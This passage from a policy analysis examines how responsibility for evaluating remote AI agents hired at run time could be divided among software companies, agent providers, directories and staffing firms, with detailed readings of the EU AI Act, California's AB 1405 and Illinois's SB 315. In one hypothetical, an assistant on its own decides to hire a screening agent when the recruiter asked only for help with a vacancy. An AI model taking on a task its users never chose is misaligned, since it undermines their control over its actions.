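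The firm can also limit how much a bad hire costs. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) describes a trial in the FCA's sandbox, where companies test new products under supervision. An AI agent bought nine small pizzas under an arrangement with Lloyds Bank that capped each payment and total monthly spending. The agent never received the account's security details. A firm that set limits of $50 per hire and $200 per month could lose no more than $200 a month in payments, however badly its assistant chose. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

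Spending limits do not protect applicants, because the firm cannot get their CVs back once a dishonest remote provider has copied them. The firm should therefore also limit the data it sends, although an agent needs work histories to rank people, and these can identify someone even without a name.

The firm could forbid the assistant to hire agents for some tasks. It might let the assistant hire agents to translate advertisements or arrange interviews, but not to rank applicants or read their medical information. The firm would only have to recognise the kind of task, which a small firm can do as well as a large one. It would lose the benefit of a good screening agent, but it could still rank applicants itself or use an agent it had investigated properly.

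Consumers should have a lighter duty still. A person who asks an assistant to book a hotel has no purchasing department and cannot negotiate with a remote provider. If the assistant hires a bad booking agent, the person usually bears the loss, whereas a staffing firm's bad choice mostly harms other people. The ICO and CMA recommend that consumers check what their agent can do without asking, give it limited access at first and review its permissions. These precautions are sensible, but they cover only the consumer's own agent, not the agents it hires. Consumers should be especially careful with other people's data. Malcolm gives the example of an agent that seeks access to someone's contacts to send invitations.

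If consumers carry less of the duty, someone else must carry more, and one candidate is the company that supplies the personal agent. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes a US discussion draft under which agents would owe consumers fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put another person's interests first. An agent that hired a poor service because the agent's maker earned a commission would presumably breach them. Responsibility could instead fall on whoever made the mistake, as six large banks have proposed for purchases by AI agents in voluntary principles described by InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). A consumer who set a sensible limit would then not have to pay for an error that the assistant or the remote agent made within it.

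Asking the consumer to approve each hire has limited value. The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would require approval of individual purchases when someone pays the company behind the agent to propose the deal, according to PYMNTS's *EU Targets AI Shopping Agents in Digital Consumer Overhaul*. That usefully alerts the shopper to a conflict of interest, but Media Drum World warns that a person who approves a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake was not theirs. If the assistant asks only whether it may hire version 4.2 of an unfamiliar agent, the consumer has no basis for answering and may take on responsibility by pressing "yes". The request should instead state the price, what data the assistant will send and which company will receive them.

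## The case for dividing the duty and using independent assessors

A staffing firm can decide which tasks its assistant may delegate, but it cannot inspect the screening agent. The remote provider can inspect the agent but has never seen the firm's vacancies. No party could do all five kinds of evaluation well, so it seems sensible for each to check what it can see and share its findings with the others. Three publications from 2026 support some version of this arrangement, although they divide responsibility on different principles.

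### Visibility, control and contracts

*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party can see. Model developers would document what they know about how their models behave with other agents, and state where they had not tested this. The companies that build AI systems and the organisations that deploy them would do most of the testing, because they see where the systems are used. Nugteren accepts that no company can test every possible partner, so the tests would cover kinds of situation, such as conflicting instructions or a partner that pursues a different goal. The software company might test what its assistant does when a screening agent asks for data that the recruiter has told the assistant not to share.

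Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) to show that testing agents separately is not enough. Two language models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when the researchers combined them, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. The paper, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, concerns people who set out to cause harm, so it is weaker evidence that an assistant and a screening agent will go wrong by accident. Both models are also now old.

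Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, instead base responsibility on control, arguing that whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or limit a risk should be responsible for it. Their paper is about AI agents that operate a person's existing account on a platform, such as an agent that logs into a shop for its user, so the roles only roughly match those involved when an AI system hires a remote agent.

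| Party in *Delegation Rights* | What it would answer for | Nearest party in the recruiting example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the agent's authority, privacy breaches, missing logs, misleading claims of compliance | The software company for the assistant, the remote provider for the screening agent |
| Host platform | Arbitrary exclusion of certified agents, refusals without logged reasons, careless security | The directory operator, in part |
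| Account holder | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, overriding required warnings | The staffing firm |
| Independent certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, unmanaged conflicts of interest, failure to update standards after known risks | An outside assessor |

These principles assign liability but don't require anyone to test agents, and Zhang and Xu say that their economic model does not produce a unique liability rule. The account holder's share is light because it covers mostly deliberate wrongdoing. A staffing firm that carelessly let its assistant hire anyone might not be liable at all under this scheme, whereas Nugteren would expect the firm to test. The lighter duty suits a consumer better than a business.

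Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) focus more on how the parties record their responsibilities. Their manifesto, *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, comes from a field that studies how to build software from services run by different organisations. They complain that agents advertise themselves in unverified, non-binding descriptions. They want each agent to have a capability contract that states precisely which goals it accepts, how uncertain its results are and what constraints it works under. A separate delegation contract would state what authority the hirer had given the agent, for how long, and how the hirer could withdraw it. Capability contracts, certificates and marketplace rules would specify who is responsible for what.

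The controls would increase with the agent's autonomy. An agent that only advises would need to explain its advice and record where it came from, while one that acts alone in high-stakes matters would need certification, an audit and a liability model. Beheshti and colleagues acknowledge that a contract between the user and the agent's provider does not settle whether the provider, the model developer, the toolmakers or the platform is responsible. They leave that question to future research, so the manifesto does not specify who should test the screening agent for age bias.

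The three approaches give different answers if the screening agent overlooks Polish forklift licences. Under Nugteren's division, the staffing firm should have tested the agent on Polish applications, because it knew it would be sending them. Under Zhang and Xu's principle, the remote provider would be responsible for a misleading claim if it had advertised the agent for Polish vacancies, but the firm would be responsible if it had overridden a warning. With a capability contract, the assistant could have seen that the agent handled only English-language applications and looked for another.

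These answers are compatible, and the contracts would also fill a gap that Nugteren identifies. Deployers currently have no standard way to specify, before they buy, how agents must behave together, or to verify afterwards that they do. But the company that notices a fault may not be able to fix it. For example, a recruiter may be the first to see that a ranking is odd, while only the remote provider can correct the agent. A duty to check should therefore include a duty to report faults to whoever can fix them.

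### One division for the recruiting example

The division below is inferred from what each party can see and change. Most rows list two parties, and the arithmetic in the next part shows why.

| What someone checks | Who does it | What record it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The directory operator confirms the company and its control of the address; the software company makes the assistant check the signature at each hire | A signed entry with the company's legal name, the address and the date of the check |
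| Security | The remote provider tests its agent; the software company tests how the assistant handles hostile replies | The version, date and methods, with any faults that remain |
| Quality of work | The remote provider tests the agent on stated kinds of job; the staffing firm tries it on past vacancies | Results by kind of job, language and group of applicants, and a list of what nobody tested |
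| Dangerous capability | The model developer tests the model; the remote provider tests the agent with its tools and permissions | The model version, the tools attached, the harms tested and the safeguards assumed |
| Behaviour in combination | The software company tests the assistant with sample agents; the staffing firm reviews real results | The versions and settings that worked together, and known failures |

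A record containing only the word "passed" would be little use to the next party. Suppose the model developer reports that it tested the model without internet access. The remote provider, which has given its screening agent a web browser, then knows the result does not cover its product and it has to test again. If the developer had reported only that the model was safe, the provider might have relied on that.

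Some information should also travel back along the chain. If the staffing firm discovers that the assistant cuts the dates from CVs, both the software company and the remote provider need to know. Outsiders may notice faults that none of these companies can see. For instance, a charity that helps older people find work might learn that several staffing firms keep rejecting its clients. Nugteren recommends giving users, researchers and civil society groups a formal way to report such patterns to regulators. Nugteren also wants agents to carry verifiable identifiers, without which the charity's complaint might never reach the right provider.

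### When a second check helps

Suppose the directory operator tests screening agents and misses 30% of the bad ones. The software company runs its own test and misses 40%. If the two tests fail independently, the share of bad agents that pass both is

0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12%

Out of 100 bad agents, the directory operator lets 30 through and the software company catches 18 of those. If the software company only checks for the directory's badge, all 30 pass. In both cases, the staffing firm would see two approvals for each agent that passes.

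The 12% figure holds only if the software company is as good at catching the agents that the directory operator missed as it is at catching bad agents in general. It may well be worse at catching them, because an agent that hides its faults well enough to pass one test has a good chance of passing a similar one. If both companies use the same invented CVs, the software company might miss 80% of the 30, and 24 would pass. If their tests are very different, fewer than 12% could pass, and the software company might even catch all 30.

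Checks can also overlap less obviously, such as when both companies rely on the same documents from the remote provider or use the same language model to judge the results. Nearly all the prominent agents in the AI Agent Index ran on models from three families, so an assessor could easily share a blind spot with the agent it was assessing. By contrast, a directory operator that sends invented applications and a staffing firm that tracks how its recruits perform are less likely to make the same mistakes.

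The 12% figure applies only when both parties look for the same fault, so dividing the work by subject does not give this protection by itself. If only the directory operator checks identity and only the remote provider tests for bias, an impostor that the operator misses may face no other identity check.

More checks also exclude more good agents. If each test wrongly rejects 10% of them, again independently, the share of good agents that fail at least one is

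1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.19, or 19%

Losing a fifth of the good agents may be acceptable for work that decides who gets a job, but it would be hard to justify for arranging interviews.

### What an independent assessor would need

An outside assessor could provide a second check, independent of the remote provider's own. Zhang and Xu compare three kinds of certifier. A platform knows its own systems well but may refuse to certify its competitors' agents. A government body has more authority and no products to favour, but may be too slow to keep up with the technology. Zhang and Xu suggest that independent certifiers under public oversight become more attractive when the platform competes with the companies whose agents it would judge.

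An assessor certifying the screening agent would need the remote provider to share the agent's instructions and logs and to announce changes. It would also need a way to confirm that hirers receive the version it tested. Beheshti and colleagues list among their open research questions how to retest an agent after a change to its model, instructions or tools, so even a well-funded certifier could not rely on an established method.

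The assessor would also need a standard to test against, and the proposals so far say little about the quality of an agent's work. Zhang and Xu list six requirements for certification:

- privacy and limits on data use
- limits on the load placed on other systems
- clear authorisation and identity
- reliable logs
- security and response to incidents
- readiness to accept liability

A screening agent could satisfy all six and still choose poor supervisors. A certificate that covered Nugteren's examples (the agent's tools, autonomy and handling of data) would leave the same gap. Someone would have to decide how well an agent must rank applicants, and how large a difference between older and younger applicants is acceptable.

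Zhang and Xu also want certificates to be specific to a task, so that permission to compare products does not become permission to pay for them. Similarly, a certificate for ranking warehouse staff should not cover ranking nurses. This would make certificates more informative, but it would also make certification more expensive, since a provider that served ten kinds of employer might need ten certificates.

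The remote provider would probably pay the assessor, which would give the assessor a reason to please it. Zhang and Xu suggest published standards, periodic review, rights of appeal and limits on conflicts of interest. They warn that certification could still become too lenient, create a barrier for new companies or come under the influence of the providers being assessed.

### California's auditors and Illinois's audits

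Two American states passed relevant laws in 2026. California's AB 1405, which became law in September, regulates AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of them, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

The Act's rules on independence would help with the problem of who pays. An auditor may accept a reasonable fee but may not have any other interest likely to impair its judgement. It may not audit a system that it helped to design or operate, or assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had a significant role in the subject of the audit. The auditor's report must state what it did not assess and any important gaps in its access. This information would be very useful to a staffing firm, but the auditor must give the report to the audited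 company, and the Act does not require either of them to show it to hirers.

AB 1405 covers only audits that assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of the screening agent's safeguards against age discrimination might be covered if state law makes those safeguards necessary. A test of whether the agent picks good warehouse supervisors would not be, so an unregistered company could still sell one. Auditors must assign competent staff and describe their methods, but registration does not prove their skill, and the registry must state that California does not endorse them. Most importantly, AB 1405 does not require the remote provider, or anyone else, to have an audit.

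CIO Dive reports that a companion bill, SB 813, establishes how third-party organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would also have had a new commission write advanced safety standards that went well beyond the legal minimum. A certifier of remote agents would need similar standards for each type of work.

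Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

The Illinois law applies to developers of the most advanced models, so it might cover the company that trained the screening agent's model but is unlikely to cover a small company that sells the agent. It also has a narrow subject, catastrophic risks, and requires developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing them, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Before the bill was signed, the law firm Akerman explained that auditors would determine whether developers follow their own protocols. An audit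 could therefore confirm that a developer had followed its plan even if the plan was weak.

Illinois's audits could still help with one row of the table. The law includes rules on publishing audit results, so a remote provider could learn whether the developer of its model had run the promised tests for dangerous capabilities. For the other four rows, neither state requires anyone to use an outside assessor before a system hires a remote agent.

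### Many hands

Each extra party also makes it easier for the others to disclaim responsibility. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are so fragmented that no participant has a complete view of the risks or is fully responsible for them. Companies further along the chain have to rely on assurances from those before them, which may come too late or be too vague to use. Some toolmakers fall outside the EU AI Act's main roles.

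This could easily happen with the screening agent. The remote provider assumes that the software company will test the agent with its assistant. The software company assumes that the directory operator would not list a bad agent, and the operator assumes that the remote provider tested it. The staffing firm sees a well-known assistant, a respectable directory and a confidently worded agent card, and assumes that the other three parties have done their work. As a result, no one has tested how the agent treats older applicants, even though no one has lied.

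Sharing the duty can let through more bad agents than leaving it to one party. Suppose the directory operator and the software company each test less carefully because the other is also checking, and each now misses 60% of bad agents. Even if their mistakes are independent, 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% get through. The directory operator's careful test would have let through only 30% by itself.

It would also be hard to establish afterwards who had failed. Nugteren cites *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the records and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of cases. Newer models may do better, but these investigators had complete logs, which a staffing firm would not have.

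### One party answerable by default

A law or contract could reduce this problem by making one party answerable for the whole evaluation of each hire, unless it can show good reason to rely on somebody else. That party would have to produce evidence for each check the task required, and it would be in breach if it had merely assumed that a check had happened. It would not have to run every test or pay for every harm.

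The software company is the natural choice while its assistant uses its original directories and settings, because the company takes part in every such hire and can make the assistant refuse an agent. If the staffing firm adds its own directory or switches off a control, it should become answerable for the hires that result. The remote provider would likewise be answerable for any translation agent that its screening agent hired, because its system then does the hiring. Cost might favour a different default, but any clear rule would prevent the circle of assumptions described above.

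Suppose the assistant finds version 4.2 of the screening agent. The software company can rely on a signed directory entry from last week to confirm the remote provider's identity. An outside security report covers version 4.1, so it is sufficient only if the provider can show that the changes in 4.2 did not affect security. The bias results cover office jobs in English, so they are not evidence about warehouse supervisors in Poland. The software company must then arrange a suitable test or have the assistant tell the recruiter that it found no acceptable agent.

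The default party might still collect certificates without checking whether they are reliable. It could guard against this by retesting a few approved agents at random. If 30% of the agents that an assessor approves are bad, and the retest always detects a bad one, retesting ten would find at least one bad agent 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). Ten tests might not expose an assessor whose approvals were wrong 3% of the time.

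The rule would also fail if the default party could not obtain the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that companies can have formal responsibilities without the practical means to meet them. A small software company cannot force a large remote provider to hand over its test results, so the other parties would need a duty to supply their records on request. Without that duty, the software company's only protection would be to refuse to hire the agent, and it might lose customers to a competitor that required less evidence.

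## What the EU AI Act requires when an agent is hired at run time

Under the EU AI Act, a company that supplies part of a high-risk AI system must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information it needs to comply with the Act. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so this duty seems to give a small software company the help it would need. But when an assistant finds a screening agent halfway through a job, there may be no written agreement. The Act clearly requires the seller of a screening agent to evaluate it, but is much less clear about who must evaluate the agent and the assistant together.

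None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Late technical standards will not automatically postpone these dates.

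Some systems will stay exempt for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the remote provider launches its screening agent in November 2027 and doesn't change the design significantly, the agent could still be ranking applicants in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. An assistant launched in 2028 would have to meet them, but it could still hire this agent, and a standard agent card need not show that the agent is exempt.

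### The legal role of each party

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A distributor is a company in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes an AI system available on the EU market. One company can have several roles.

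The Act does not define "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an AI agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. According to the paper, agents that screen CVs and rank candidates are high-risk.

| Party | Probable role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Provider of the assistant | Assess, test, document and monitor the assistant |
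| Remote provider | Provider of the screening agent | The same for the screening agent |
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for companies that build on it; assess systemic risks if it is among the most capable |
| Staffing firm | Deployer of the assistant, and arguably of the screening agent | Follow the instructions, oversee the system and tell applicants about it |
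| Directory operator | Distributor if it sells agents; perhaps none if it only lists them | Check markings and documents |

The remote provider's role is the clearest, because its product exists to rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give almost the same product, a system that employment agencies use to match candidates with vacancies, as an example of a high-risk system. The remote provider must therefore manage the agent's risks, examine its training data for bias, test its accuracy and write instructions for use. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. These duties apply even if the provider's servers are in the United States, as long as someone uses the ranking in the EU.

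For recruitment systems, however, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. It then attaches a CE marking, which can be digital, and registers the system in a public EU database. The software company could program its assistant to refuse any screening agent that lacked the marking or the registration. This check would be easy to run and would exclude sellers who ignored the Act, along with older agents exempt from it, but passing it would show only that the remote provider claims to comply.

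The staffing firm is a deployer of the assistant. It may also be a deployer of the screening agent, since the assistant uses the agent on the firm's behalf. A deployer must follow a high-risk system's instructions for use, but nobody at the firm would have received the screening agent's instructions, or perhaps known they existed.

It is less clear which of the Act's roles a directory operator has. Under the Act, making a system available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A marketplace that takes the customer's payment and arranges access to the agent arguably does this, although it could reply that the seller supplies the agent from the seller's own servers. An index that only returns the agent's address probably doesn't make the agent available.

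Even a marketplace that is a distributor has light duties. Before making a high-risk system available, it must check that the system has a CE marking, a declaration of conformity and instructions for use. It must not offer a system that it has reason to think breaks the rules, but it does not have to send the agent any test applications. If it sold the agent under its own name, it would become the provider and have much heavier duties. Putting a quality badge on another company's agent probably would not make it the provider.

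### When linked systems count as one

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, would make it hard for the software company to treat its assistant as a separate system. The Act can exempt preparatory tasks from the high-risk rules, and the assistant might qualify on its own if it only collects applications and converts them to a common format. But if several AI systems form part of a more complex one and together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission would classify them as a single system. It would do the same for agents that interact through linked actions, provided that together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. This is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into pieces.

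The assistant and the screening agent together determine which ten applicants the recruiter sees first, so the pair would probably count as high-risk under the draft. This would be true even though the recruiter makes the final decision, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose.

A remote agent that only converts file formats could stay outside the high-risk rules if it is separable and its output does not materially influence how anyone examines an application. A translation agent is harder to classify because its translations feed into the ranking. If it mistranslates the name of a forklift licence, a qualified applicant may drop off the list.

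The draft only helps to decide whether a system is high-risk. It does not identify the provider when the system's parts belong to different companies and first exchanged messages a few seconds ago. It also relies on the system's intended purpose, but does not explain whose intention counts when no person chose the remote agent.

The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but as of late November it does not appear to have done so. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on responsibilities along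 the AI value chain, the subject of Article 25, according to its list of planned guidance, reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. No draft of these seems to be public yet.

### When the staffing firm could become the provider

A company can become the provider of a system it did not build. Under Article 25(1), whose amended text is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

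If the software company bought the screening agent's service and sold it as a feature under its own brand, the trademark rule would probably make the company the provider of that agent too. Merely showing another company's ranking in the assistant's window may not be enough to trigger the rule.

Under the rule on purpose, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission warns that a company cannot present a system as suitable for almost anything, leave high-risk uses open and then deny that it intended them. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertisements showed the assistant choosing candidates.

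The following table applies these rules to the recruiting example. In every case, the remote provider remains the provider of its own screening agent.

| How the assistant came to rank applicants | Probable provider of the assistant as a high-risk system | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software company sells it for recruitment, with a directory built in | Software company | Ranking is part of the purpose it described |
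| The software company sells it for general office work and does not consistently exclude recruitment | Software company | The draft guidelines would include recruitment in its purpose |
| The software company clearly excludes recruitment, but the staffing firm sets the assistant up to rank applicants | Staffing firm | It changed the purpose |
| The software company clearly excludes recruitment; the recruiter asks only for help with a vacancy, and the assistant decides to hire the screening agent | Unclear | No person chose the new purpose |
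| The staffing firm adds its own directory to a recruitment assistant | Perhaps the staffing firm | The addition may be a substantial modification |

Schnurr (2026) discusses similar cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. A company that licenses a general-purpose system and builds a CV-ranking tool on it clearly becomes a provider. It is less clear whether an employer becomes one when its personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. A low threshold for becoming a provider would give many ordinary employers duties they are poorly equipped to meet.

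Schnurr finds Article 25(1)(c), the rule on changes of purpose, "not well-suited" to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, because the rule covers changes made by a person or company, not by software. The best solution is probably to judge the software company by what it could foresee. A company that gives a general assistant access to an open directory knows that the assistant may find agents for recruitment, and could program it to refuse them. If the company does not program that refusal, its claim to have excluded recruitment is weak. The draft guidelines are consistent with this approach, because they take account of high-risk uses that a system's capabilities make feasible and foreseeable.

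### Whether a hire is a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Schnurr lists adding external tools among the changes that may alter a system's risks.

An ordinary hire does not change the assistant's code or settings. If the software company planned for hiring and properly assessed it, hiring an unfamiliar agent should not count as a substantial modification. But the company would have to show that the assistant met the Act's requirements whichever agent it hired, which it could hardly do for agents that nobody had tested. Writing "may hire any agent" in its assessment would not be enough.

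The staffing firm takes on more responsibility if it connects a directory that the software company did not plan for. The assistant may then hire agents that the original assessment did not cover, and the firm may become the provider of the modified system. This resembles the default rule proposed above, but the legal consequences are heavier, since the firm might need to carry out a new conformity assessment.

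A change in the remote agent can also affect the assistant. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates the risk of an operation and passes its score to others, including one that warns when patients deteriorate. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the warning system's makers tested it with the old scores, so it may now perform worse. The update may not be a substantial modification of either system. Similarly, if a new version of the screening agent scored everyone lower, an unchanged assistant that drops applicants with fewer than 60 points would drop more of them.

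If the staffing firm does become the provider, the software company is no longer the provider of that system, but Article 25(2) usually requires it to cooperate closely with the staffing firm. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. The software company owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. A staffing firm that ignored such a warning could therefore have all of a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needed to perform them.

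Article 25(3) makes product manufacturers responsible for certain AI safety components, for instance in lifts, and does not affect the recruiting example.

### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) comes closest to a rule about hired agents. It applies to the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process "used or integrated" in that system. They must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of items covered.

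The screening agent is an AI system, the remote provider sells the agent's work as a service, and the assistant uses the agent. On an ordinary reading, the software company and the remote provider therefore need a written agreement.

The exception for free and open-source software is unlikely to help them. It covers tools, services, processes and components that a third party makes accessible to the public under an open-source licence. It does not list complete AI systems, and it excludes general-purpose models. Even if the remote provider published the screening agent's code, the assistant would be using a copy on the provider's servers, under the provider's terms of service.

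The Act's requirements are less clear if the two companies have no agreement. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) considers a high-risk system that connects to an outside service only at run time. The service's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it, and a written agreement seems infeasible. Schnurr therefore recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would get any information it needed from its own suppliers. A recital to the Act offers some support for this limit because it refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system".

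This would protect the owner of an online map from legal questions about every recruitment system that looks up a postcode. But with hired agents, it would perversely leave the software company with less access to information when it had prepared less. If the company negotiated contracts with five screening agents, all five remote providers would have a duty to help it, but none would if it let the assistant hire any agent without a contract.

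Schnurr's two papers belong to a CERRE series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE states that these companies are not responsible for the papers' contents. It is fair to object to burdening suppliers that know nothing about the high-risk use, but large suppliers of online services would benefit from a narrow duty.

Under the stricter reading, a high-risk system may not use a remote agent without a written agreement, because the Act requires one. The software company would have to make agreements in advance, and its assistant could choose only among agents covered by those agreements. This reading follows the wording more closely, and companies would no longer benefit from failing to prepare. However, it would also prevent hiring from an open directory for every high-risk use, which the Act's drafters may never have considered.

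Standard terms might make agreements quicker. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may recommend voluntary terms, though it does not appear to have published any yet. A remote provider could link to such terms from its agent card, and the assistant could accept them when hiring the agent. But the agreement has to be with the software company, as provider of the high-risk system, while the customer paying for the work may be the staffing firm. The assistant would therefore also need authority to make contracts for the software company. A right to see test results would also be of little use if the assistant sent the applications before anyone had read the results.

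A supplier with an agreement would not have to disclose everything. Schnurr argues that each request must relate to one of the provider's duties under the Act, and that a provider may ask for more when an input has more effect on the system's risks. A remote agent that produces the whole ranking should therefore disclose much more than a map service. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could show especially sensitive information to a regulator or trusted third party rather than to the provider, but acknowledges that Article 25(4) currently provides no separate legal basis for this.

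### Duties that do not depend on an agreement

The software company still has its other duties when there is no agreement. Under Article 9, it must identify and reduce the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of its assistant. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. The company must therefore plan for bad agents, as it must under the Cyber Resilience Act, and here these include agents that rank people unfairly. Article 9 does not, however, require it to test every agent in the directory.

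Article 15 is more demanding. It requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, and the system's technical documentation must report its accuracy for the specific groups of people it will assess. Suppose the assistant can hire any of 40 screening agents, but the software company has tested only ten. The company cannot report how accurately the assistant would rank applicants over 50 if it hired one of the other 30. It would have to limit the assistant to the ten, test the rest, or get test results from someone else.

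Article 12 also requires the assistant to keep logs. As Schnurr notes, a provider usually has no access to an outside service's logs. The assistant could record what it sent and the ten names it received, but not why the screening agent rejected the other 390 applicants.

Article 72(2) comes nearest to requiring someone to evaluate the pair. Both companies, as providers of high-risk systems, must monitor their systems after they go on sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. The software company might notice that some remote agents return strange rankings, and the remote provider that one assistant keeps sending CVs without dates. But this monitoring begins only once the systems are assessing real people. If something goes seriously wrong, the software company must investigate, but Schnurr finds no duty on suppliers to help beyond what Article 25(4) covers.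 On Schnurr's narrower reading of that article, a remote provider without a contract could refuse to help.

Article 26 mostly requires the staffing firm to use the assistant properly. The firm must follow the instructions for use, monitor the assistant, assign a competent person to oversee it, and keep any logs under the firm's control for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If the firm has reason to think the assistant endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the assistant and report the problem. None of these duties requires the firm to test the screening agent. But if the instructions limit the assistant to an approved list, the firm would breach Article 26 by adding another directory.

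Article 86 may also entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A firm that received only ten names would struggle to give that explanation.

### Model developers and the Code of Practice

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine the models' developers since August 2026. Article 53 requires a developer to give documentation of its model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on the model. This helps the software company and the remote provider, but the staffing firm has no equivalent right to the documentation. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which are generally the most capable ones. These developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce risks of large-scale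 harm.

Model developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter lists possible sources of systemic risk, including access to other AI systems as tools, collusion between systems, and conflicts or failures of coordination between them. A developer that follows the Code should consider these when it assesses systemic risks such as large-scale cyberattacks. The developer would probably not have to investigate why one screening agent gives older applicants lower scores.

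The Code also requires developers to assign responsibility for systemic risks within their own organisations. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report on this commitment, lists responsibilities for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The commitment does not divide work between the model developer and the companies that later build or hire agents.

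### What software companies should do meanwhile

Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour changes in ways that cannot be traced. An assistant that can hire any agent in an open directory has no complete list of connected systems, and the assistant's results may change whenever a remote provider updates an agent. On their view, the software company could hardly sell such an assistant for recruitment. The paper appeared in April 2026, before the amendments became law, but National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

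Nugteren proposes testing kinds of situation rather than every partner, which leaves more room for new agents. This testing could satisfy much of Article 9, but it would not supply accuracy figures for a ranking produced by an untested agent. Schnurr would protect remote providers from requests for those figures if they have no contract. The software company could then be unable to meet its formal duties, as Gardhouse and colleagues warn.

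For recruitment, the stricter conclusion seems right, because the accuracy figures have to come from tests of the real agents. The software company can still let the assistant choose at run time among agents with suitable test results. The dispute over Article 25(4) would then matter less in practice, because the company would normally have contracts with those agents' suppliers.

### A travel booking

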